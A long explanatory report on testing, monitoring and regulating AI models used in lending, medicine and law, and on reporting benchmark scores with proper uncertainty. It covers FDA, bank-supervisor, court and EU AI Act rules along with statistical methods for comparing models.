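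Confidence scores are least useful for omissions, because a system gives no score to a clause it missed. Fixed rules can help. Legion's AI has to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. The lender could similarly send its staff every agreement with an amendment, a missing page or an unreadable scan, whatever the model's confidence score. To test the rules, the lender can plant such agreements among ordinary ones and count how many reach its staff.

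### Monitoring, stopping and retesting

After launch, the lender can have someone reread 50 randomly chosen agreements each month without seeing the system's list. If a new scanner made the system miss covenants in 10% of agreements, one month of rereading would almost certainly reveal it. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance of finding a miss in any given month would be about 40%. Simple counts can give an earlier warning with little work. For example, a sudden fall in the average number of covenants listed per agreement suggests a fault.

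The lender should decide in advance when it will stop using the system. For example, it might suspend the system after two misses among the 600 agreements it rereads in a year. This rule would catch a system with a 1% failure rate in 98% of years. It would also suspend a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 500 in about a third of years. A lender that can easily return to manual review may accept those false alarms.

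The lender should test the system again whenever it changes the model version, the prompt, the search tool or the software that reads scans. To reduce the work, it can run the old and new versions on the same agreements and review only those where the lists differ. It should keep some agreements that nobody has used to adjust the system, since repeated tuning on one set will make the results on that set look too good.

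Good records make retesting easier. Duke logs the answer, citations and any feedback each time someone uses a saved task, so the team can reassess the task after a model update and find the users a fault may have affected.

Hospitals can now also get a voluntary certificate for this sort of work from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The Commission issued guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certificate covers a hospital's own procedures and does not validate any particular AI product, so a certified hospital still needs evidence for each tool it uses.

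### The case for starting sooner

This testing takes time, and the existing process has errors too. If the lender's staff miss a covenant in 1 in 100 agreements, requiring the system to miss one in no more than 1 in 500 could mean using the less accurate process for another year. Organisations often don't know their own error rate, and may hold a model to a standard they have never applied to their staff.

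Delay can also hurt people who get no service now. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* points to provider shortages and cost as barriers to renewing a prescription. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. These are the company's figures, and faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths. But without the AI, a patient who has run out of blood pressure pills may have to go without them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

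Some outputs are easy to check, such as a covenant that a system has quoted and highlighted on the page. An organisation can reasonably start using the system for these after a modest test, and collect better evidence while using it.

This is a strong argument for early use with a person checking each result, which is how Utah began, but a weaker one for removing the person. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. Easy checking also does not help with covenants that are missing from the list.

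A model may also be riskier than employees who have the same error rate. Ten employees tend to make different mistakes, while one model may misread the same clause in every agreement that uses a particular template. The lender could then miss the same covenant in hundreds of loans.

### How much evidence is enough?

The lender can answer this by comparing the system with what it does now. Suppose a full review by staff costs $400 per agreement, and the system with a short human check costs $100. If staff miss a covenant in a share *h* of agreements and each miss costs *L* on average, the current process costs 400 + *hL* per agreement. The system is cheaper as long as its own miss rate, after the human check, is below

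(400 + *hL* − 100) / *L*, or *h* + 300/*L*.

The table shows this break-even rate for four cases, and how many agreements the lender would have to test without a miss to be 95% confident that the model beats it.

| Staff miss rate | Cost of a miss | Break-even rate for the system | Agreements to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | 1.6% | 190 |
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | 1.03% | 290 |
| 1 in 500 | $50,000 | 0.8% | 370 |
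| 1 in 500 | $1 million | 0.23% | 1,300 |

The limit of 1 in 500 therefore makes sense for a lender with careful staff and large potential losses. A lender with less careful staff could start with a much smaller test. To know which row applies, a lender has to measure its staff's miss rate on the same agreements, using the same definition of a miss.

If reading each test agreement from scratch costs $400, a test of 1,300 agreements costs $520,000. The system saves $300 in review costs per agreement, so the organisation recovers the cost of the test after about 1,730 agreements. A large bank might do so in months. A lender that signs 200 agreements a year would need almost nine years, and would probably do better to keep full human review and use the system as a second reader.

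The formula is also based on average losses and on the assumption that the lender bears them all. One missed covenant on a very large loan could threaten a small lender's survival, so such a lender has reason to set a stricter limit than the break-even rate. In medicine, errors harm the patient while the hospital saves time, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would accept too little evidence before relying on a model.

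## What do courts, financial supervisors and health regulators require?

External rules can require more evidence than an organisation would gather in its own interest. None of the main rules in healthcare, finance or law accepts a public benchmark score as sufficient evidence that a model is fit for a particular job, but many require no other evidence before people start using the model.

### Medical software in the United States

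The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. Makers usually need the FDA's permission before selling a device, unless it is low-risk. Most makers of AI devices get permission by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while the riskiest devices generally need their own clinical evidence. A maker can also agree on a plan for future software changes with the FDA, and then make those changes without applying again.

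The FDA requires evidence about a device's intended use, so a high score on medical exam questions would not be enough. For software that finds fractures, the agency would want to know how many the software misses on X-rays like those it will be used on in hospitals. FDA authorisation doesn't guarantee strong evidence, since very few authorised AI devices have links to registered prospective trials. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Makers still need evidence, but they have less official advice on what it should look like.

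Much of the software that clinicians use never goes through this process. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's final, non-binding interpretation. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

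1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Under the guidance, software that gives a single specific answer fails the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the guidance's examples, a small addition can change a product's status.

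| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device rules apply |
|---|---|
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble | Predicts it for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and recent treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

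The first row matters most for multimodal models, because the same model can summarise written radiology reports and read the scans. A company may not need FDA review to sell it for summarising reports, but would need review to sell it for reading scans. The FDA's definition of a medical image covers pictures of the body and pictures taken or used for a medical purpose, so a scanned referral letter is presumably not one. Software that misreads a dose on such a letter could therefore fall outside the device rules, even though the mistake might be as dangerous as a missed fracture.

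The fourth condition relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, but the exclusion doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians can miss a wrong answer when a source seems to support it.

### Where general-purpose chatbots fall

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. Decision support for patients or caregivers is generally a medical device, according to a summary of the guidance by the CITI Program, which trains researchers. A company selling a chatbot specifically to tell patients which illness they have would therefore probably need FDA authorisation.

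A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its maker's intended use, which the FDA can infer from advertising as well as labels. A chatbot offered for any topic is not normally a device just because people ask it about chest pain. But makers promote their models' medical abilities, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional. Saying a model is good at health questions is not quite the same as offering it to diagnose disease, but a patient may not notice the difference.

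The FDA has begun to consider rules for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). On that scale, a tool that can start a clinical order poses a much higher risk than one that gives patients general information.

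This would be a sensible way to decide how much evidence to require, because it depends on what the model is used for, not how advanced it is. But a discussion paper is not binding, and a framework for devices would not by itself settle whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a device.

### Bank models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7, a letter that was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

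The new guidance still describes good practice. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, and then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank urgently needs to use the model before validating it, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It should also validate models it buys, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. This work can include comparing a model with other models, so a benchmark score might contribute. But the guidance warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be high-risk if people misuse it.

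The guidance does not apply to generative AI, which a footnote excludes as too new and fast-changing. It also covers only systems that produce "quantitative estimates", so a model that lists the covenants in a loan agreement would probably fall outside it even without the footnote. The agencies still expect banks to decide for themselves what controls such tools need.

The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI but had not issued it as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

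Bank supervisors were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

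On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued its own framework for examiners, which does cover generative AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. It suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, however sophisticated the system is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By that reasoning, a top ranking does not justify lighter supervision of a model.

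The framework also suggests that banks might monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it creates no enforceable standards. An examiner can ask a lender how it tested the model it uses to read loan covenants, but the framework does not define what testing would be sufficient.

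Other laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. For example, a US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, and citing a model's accuracy doesn't meet that duty.

British guidance defines a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement's definition includes systems with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can cover a tool that reads and writes text. The PRA expects independent validation, and it expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk. A bank also has to satisfy itself that a supplier's model meets the bank's standards, and to validate its own use of the product. The supplier's benchmark results would not be enough to meet most of these requirements.

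SS1/23 formally applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders. Like the US guidance, it sets no maximum error rate.

### Lawyers and the people who sign filings

US courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it and do not approve legal AI tools before lawyers use them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing's legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

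The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the association's model rules. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do, and should check its output. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task.

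In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, and found the summaries accurate. So the opinion accepts test results as a partial substitute for checking, but only if they come from the lawyer's own test on similar work. A published score could at most help the lawyer choose a tool or learn about its weaknesses.

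The opinion doesn't specify the size of the smaller set. If the lawyer tests 50 contracts and finds no errors, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. In a set of 1,000 contracts, that would mean nearly 60 faulty summaries. That error rate might be acceptable for deciding which contracts to read first, but not for promising a buyer that none of the contracts has a change-of-control clause.

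Some judges have added their own rules for AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the text. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, proposed a similar certificate but decided against it in 2024. Requirements vary between courts, but they concern disclosure or checking, not the tool's measured accuracy.

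Judges have taken the same approach when explaining sanctions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He fined the lawyers $5,000 because they had not checked the decisions and had stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to confirm that the authorities they cite exist by reading them.

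Lawyers who use specialist legal tools are still responsible for false citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, and colleagues copied its false citations into a brief. The retired judge handling the dispute found the invented authorities persuasive enough to look up, which is how he discovered the problem. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000.

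Later in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, which had a policy on AI and had acted reasonably. An organisation's precautions may therefore protect it from punishment, but individual lawyers must still check their work.

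These penalties work best against errors that an opponent or judge can find, such as invented cases. If a model leaves out the most helpful precedent, the client may lose without anyone noticing the omission.

In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary asked for comments on a proposed evidence rule, Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts of the case. A general benchmark score would not show that the methods were applied reliably to those facts. The rule would not cover the research or drafting behind a brief.

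### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers all three fields, but only uses it classes as high-risk. The maker of a high-risk system must choose measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before selling it. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must state the accuracy level in the instructions and keep technical documents that let authorities check whether the system complies.

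The Act also requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how they perform.

A public benchmark could provide one of the accuracy measures if it matched the product's intended purpose, but it could not cover the other duties. The Act sets no general pass mark, so two makers could choose different thresholds for similar products. For most high-risk uses outside medicine, makers also assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests.

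In finance, the high-risk list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. It doesn't include lending to companies or detecting fraud, so the lender's covenant reader would not be high-risk if it handled only corporate loans.

In law, the high-risk list covers systems that help judges research facts or law and apply the law to a case. It doesn't cover systems that do the same work for private lawyers, so a company would have to meet the high-risk requirements to sell a research assistant to a court but not to a law firm. This distinction makes some sense because judges decide cases and a lawyer's opponent can reply, but judges also rely on what lawyers file.

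In healthcare, the list covers emergency patient triage and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for care. AI that is a medical device, or part of one, is also high-risk if EU law requires an outside assessment of the device, as it already does for most diagnostic software.

Even a system on the list may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment, as long as it doesn't profile people and poses no significant risk. This exemption could matter a great deal for document tools, because their makers may describe them as preparing files for someone else's decision. But a tool that omits an important fact from the file can change that decision.

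These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. Credit assessment and tools for judges fall under the earlier date, and medical devices under the later one.

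Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. This is a reasonable concern, because a maker can't easily show that its system is "appropriately" accurate without an agreed way to measure accuracy. Medical devices still need certification under older EU law, but a new credit-assessment tool has no equivalent test under the AI Act until December 2027.

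The makers of the underlying general-purpose models already have separate duties. They must document their evaluations of the most powerful models, and the Act allows them to use public tests for this. A public benchmark can therefore help to meet a legal requirement, but that requirement concerns the model in general, not its safety for assessing loans or reading medical records.

### How the rules compare

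The table shows who must provide evidence or check the system under each set of rules, and what a public benchmark score could add.

| Rules | Who tests or checks | When | Possible role of a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Maker, for the FDA | Usually before sale | Background to tests of the intended use |
| US decision support outside those rules | Clinician | At each use | None required |
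| US model risk guidance, excluding generative AI | Bank | Usually before first use | Comparison with other models |
| OCC framework for AI | Bank, with questions from examiners | Depends on possible harm | Not specified |
| UK guidance, SS1/23 | Bank, with independent validation | Before and during use | Minor support for validation |
| Rule 11 and professional duties | Lawyer, or litigant without one | Before signing or relying on the work | Help in choosing a tool |
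| EU high-risk rules, from 2027 or 2028 | Maker, then the organisation using it | Before sale and during use | One accuracy measure, if it fits the purpose |

Each arrangement has a different weakness. Makers have the resources to run large tests and can fix the faults they find, but they don't have every customer's documents. In the Toronto hospital's silent trial, a change of image format made a good classifier useless. A bank can test on its own files, but may not know when a supplier has changed the model. A lawyer or clinician sees each case, but is unlikely to notice a pattern of errors that affects thousands of other users.

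The rules for medical devices and the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems deal with this partly by giving duties to both makers and users. US law on legal AI places almost all the duties on the end user.

### Uses that nobody has to test in advance

Companies often test their products voluntarily, but in the United States several important uses require no test of the particular system before people rely on it:

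- a general-purpose chatbot that answers a member of the public's questions about symptoms
- a text-only tool that summarises patient records or suggests treatments to clinicians, if it meets the FDA's conditions
- a legal research or contract review product, whether lawyers or people representing themselves use it
- a generative model that reads loan agreements or company reports for a bank, unless another rule applies to the decision

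The EU's rules for high-risk AI will cover some related uses, such as assessing individuals' credit, but not private legal work or most corporate finance. A general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions will be hard to classify in Europe, where classification also depends on the maker's stated purpose.

Of these gaps, the one for chatbots is the most serious. In the Oxford-led trial, chatbots did not help people choose what to do, and no professional was there to correct the advice. People who represent themselves in court have a similar problem, because they must certify their filings as lawyers do but may not know how to check whether a case supports their argument.

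Utah has gone further than the federal rules for one use, prescription renewals. Its pilots show that a regulator can require a company to earn more independence in stages, but renewing prescriptions is a much narrower task than answering medical questions in general.

### Should regulators close the gaps?

Testing by the developer would avoid much duplicated work. Ten thousand small law firms can't each run a test with 1,500 contracts, but one developer could, and an independent body could check the results. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health providers similarly want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in reducing their own liability, but they are right that a clinician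 can't inspect a model's training data and doesn't have time to run thousands of test cases.

Punishment after the fact is also a poor substitute for testing when errors are hard to see. Patients rarely learn that a summary left out an old test result, so few can complain about it. Lawsuits give companies some incentive to be careful. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A large percentage increase is unsurprising because there were few such products in 2021, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful errors led to a lawsuit.

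Opponents of stricter rules argue that delays cause harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's two-part view of risk but warns that too strict or too loose a framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Its members include companies that would have to pay for the tests, but delay can still harm people who would otherwise have no doctor or lawyer. A model that took a regulator a year to approve would also be well behind the newest ones by the time people could use it.

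A test of a general-purpose model also could never cover everything people ask it. If a regulator approved a chatbot after testing it on 50 common illnesses, users might trust it just as much on illnesses that weren't tested. The approval would then mislead them in the same way as a high benchmark score, but with the state's authority behind it.

Existing powers may be enough in some fields. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools without new rules. This is plausible for large banks, which have specialist staff and regular examinations, but less reassuring for law firms, which have no examiner.

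New rules for medical AI could also face legal obstacles. The FDA regulates products while the states license doctors, and some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could demand evidence for the decision-support software that the Cures Act excludes from its oversight.

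The case for testing in advance is strongest when a mistake could cause serious harm and the user is unlikely to notice it, as when a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous headache to rest or a record summary omits an allergy. The case is much weaker for a first draft that a lawyer will check line by line. Regulators could therefore start with a few uses, such as advising patients whether they need emergency care, and require makers to test their tools with ordinary people as well as with written cases. They could rely on professional duties to cover most drafting and search tools, as long as professionals have the time and skill to do the checking that the rules assume.

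## How can benchmark results be reported so that readers do not overread them?

Courts and regulators don't accept a public benchmark score as proof that a model is fit for a particular job, but buyers and journalists often have little other evidence. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with the scores. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer.

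For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. The collection draws largely on leaderboards and shared databases, so it may miss settings that a developer published in a separate document, though most people who read a leaderboard won't find that document either.

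Readers can rarely compare sources, because 98.2% of the pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since the 5% threshold is the same for small and large tests, but different settings probably explain others.

Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that overgeneralise, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear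 to have published a final version. In July an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), issued advice on running automated tests but excluded the interpretation of results.

### What to put beside the score

The table lists results and checks that a benchmark's makers, or a company quoting its score, could publish with the headline figure.

| Beside the score | Misreading it prevents |
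|---|---|
| The claim the score supports, and uses it does not support | The model is fit for a whole profession |
| All-pass and partial-credit results | Mostly correct answers are safe to use as they stand |
| Several runs of each question | The model will give the same answer next time |
| An interval that allows for shared documents, and a paired test | The top model is certainly better than the next one |
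| The score without the images or document | The model must have read the file |
| Evidence-chain results | The citations will lead a checker to the right place |
| Unanswerable questions declined, and answerable ones wrongly declined | The model will admit when the file has no answer |
| Results by field | The average applies to family law or oncology |
| A separate count of serious errors | All mistakes do the same harm |
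| A human score on the same questions | A low score means the model is worse than a person |
| Contamination checks | The model will do as well on unfamiliar files |
| Agreement between the automated judge and experts | The marks are exact |

The other rows in the table depend on the claim in the first. Bean and colleagues end their review of benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They recommend that benchmark makers define precisely what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and score each ability separately. By this standard, "financial reasoning" is too broad a label for a test of finding figures in annual reports.

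They also recommend checking whether an unrelated difficulty affects the score. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1% required a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that reads a balance sheet correctly but misplaces a bracket may look unable to read balance sheets. Benchmark makers can test the formatting separately, or let the model try again, and report both results.

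Reuel and colleagues built a summary page for regulators and other readers without technical training. It has three fixed entries for each benchmark: what it measures, the main caveat, and who or what it is intended for. They describe technical gaps in plain language, so if the prompt is missing, readers learn that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. An entry for unsupported uses would help, because readers can easily assume that the listed uses are only examples.

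### How certain is the score?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a "highest number is best" habit among AI researchers, who put the top result in bold, often without testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Claude Opus 4.8 had an all-pass rate of 42.9% on the 413 questions of Legal Research Bench, so the margin is about 4.8 percentage points each way.

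A confidence interval that treats questions as independent is too narrow when questions come in groups. If a benchmark asks four questions about one badly laid-out report, a model that can't read the report may miss all four. With *m* questions per document and a correlation of *ρ* between results on the same document, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

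Drozdov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they averaged results across models. All 13 models answered every legal question, and the correlation between their results on the same question was 0.40. The factor is 1 + 12 × 0.40, or 5.8, so their 5,369 answers carry about as much information as 930 independent ones. The same applies to repeated runs, so asking 100 questions five times each is not equivalent to a test of 500 questions.

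How much repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a benchmark score depends on why the model fails. Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate on 100 questions. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every question, averaging five runs cuts the standard error from 3 points to about 1.3. If the second always gets the same 90 questions right, its standard error stays at 3 points however often the tester runs it, because the only uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark includes.

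A comparison of two models on the same questions should use a paired test. On Legal Research Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%. Opus alone passed 52 questions and GPT-5.5 alone passed 39. Both models passed or both failed the other 322, so those questions don't help to separate them. McNemar's test compares the two counts and gives (52 − 39)²/(52 + 39) = 1.86, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time.

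Only two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard passed this test. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the results support tiers of models but not a strict order. However, grouping models into a tier because neighbours don't differ significantly can put unequal models together. No neighbouring pair between GLM-5.2 (31.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.8%) differs significantly, but the ten-point gap between those two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

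Results by field are useful to buyers but rest on fewer questions. Legal Research Bench, for example, has 27 questions about agreement and disagreement between courts, and the average pass rate on these was 17.9%, with an interval from 8.5% to 28.2%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that the usual formula tends to make intervals much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all 20 right about one time in 20. NIST demonstrated one family of better methods in February 2026 on 22 models and three benchmarks.

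None of these intervals accounts for selective reporting. Kearns cites evidence that companies distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will typically be about 2.3 points above their average. This gap is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same questions, but readers can't correct for it without knowing how many versions the company tried.

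### How accurate is the marking?

AI models mark many of these tests, so a score also depends on how the answers are marked. Feng and colleagues compared several AI judges with human markers on 150 answers from DocScope, their benchmark of long PDFs. The judge they chose, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed with the human markers 97.3% of the time. The scoring method from an earlier benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, agreed with them only 80.0% of the time on the same answers. Changing the marking method could therefore change a score more than switching to a newer model would.

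The evidence scores are less certain than the answer scores. GPT-5.5, which judged whether models had marked the right regions, matched the human majority on 89.5% of 190 items. The human judges agreed with each other much less about regions than about answers, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the right region. Reporting one agreement figure for the whole benchmark would hide the difference between the two.

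It also matters whether a judge's mistakes are wrong fails or wrong passes. On Legal Research Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of attorneys equally often. But Gemini wrongly failed 9.7% of criteria and wrongly passed 2.9%, while GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% and wrongly passed 5.6%. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because, under all-pass grading, a single wrongly failed criterion makes a correct answer fail.

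### Keeping the questions secret

Contamination is easier to prevent than to detect. Drozdov and colleagues have published only five of their 413 questions. But someone who tests a company's model normally has to send the questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them for training. The company could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but it has good commercial reasons to protect them.

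*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The model and the questions go into a sealed computing environment on Google Cloud. The evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions, and cryptographic checks let both sides verify this. In medicine, "double-blind" has a different meaning: neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the real treatment.

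The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was well behind Google's best by then. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI ran the first test and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the next. The Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, supplied the unreleased questions. The announcement by Isaac and colleagues contains no scores, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show whether secret questions lower a model's results.

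Keeping the questions secret prevents the company from training on them, but similar questions may already be on the web. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because outsiders can't read it. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing whether the model passed or failed each numbered question, which is enough for paired tests, and by letting independent experts inspect a sample of the questions in private.

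Hospitals, banks and law firms may benefit more from being able to test on real files. A hospital could in principle run a company's model on its own patient records without letting the company see them. It would still need its own answer key, and it would have to confirm that the sealed environment meets its privacy duties.

NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, starting with models that read both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

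### Rewriting a headline

A press release that said "Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the field in trustworthy document reading with 78.9%" would overstate the model's DocScope result. The figure is the share of questions the model answered correctly. It does not take into account the evidence behind the answers, so the release should drop the word "trustworthy."

Readers also need to know how many questions a score is based on. DocScope has 1,124 questions, with 730 for testing and 394 for validation. Its main results table doesn't say which set it covers, but the scores fit the test set. Gemini's 75.5% on unanswerable questions matches 37 correct out of the test set's 49, while no whole number of correct answers out of the full benchmark's 78 gives that percentage. With 539 correct answers on the other 681 test questions, Gemini's total is 576 out of 730, or 78.9%.

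If the 730 questions were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96√(0.789 × 0.211/730), or about 3.0 points. The separate breakdown of evidence chains lists 591 correct answers for Gemini, so it seems to cover about 750 questions, but using that number would hardly change the margin. Correlation between answers to questions about the same document could widen it more. If the test set has about four questions per document, as the whole benchmark does, and the correlation within a document is 0.2, the margin grows to about 3.8 points. Feng and colleagues could calculate the true margin from their results for each question.

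The claim that Gemini "leads the field" also needs checking. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%, or 555 out of 730, so Gemini's lead is 21 questions. That lead is significant under McNemar's test only if 21² divided by the number of questions that only one of the two models got right exceeds 3.84. That number can therefore be at most 114, or about 16% of the set.

The published totals don't show how often the two models differed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed on 22% of the legal questions, and the same share here would leave Gemini's lead unproven. But more accurate models can differ on fewer questions, so the test could either support the lead or leave it unproven. The judge's grades also differed from people's on about 2.7% of answers, close to the size of the lead, although its mistakes would matter only if they favoured one of the two models.

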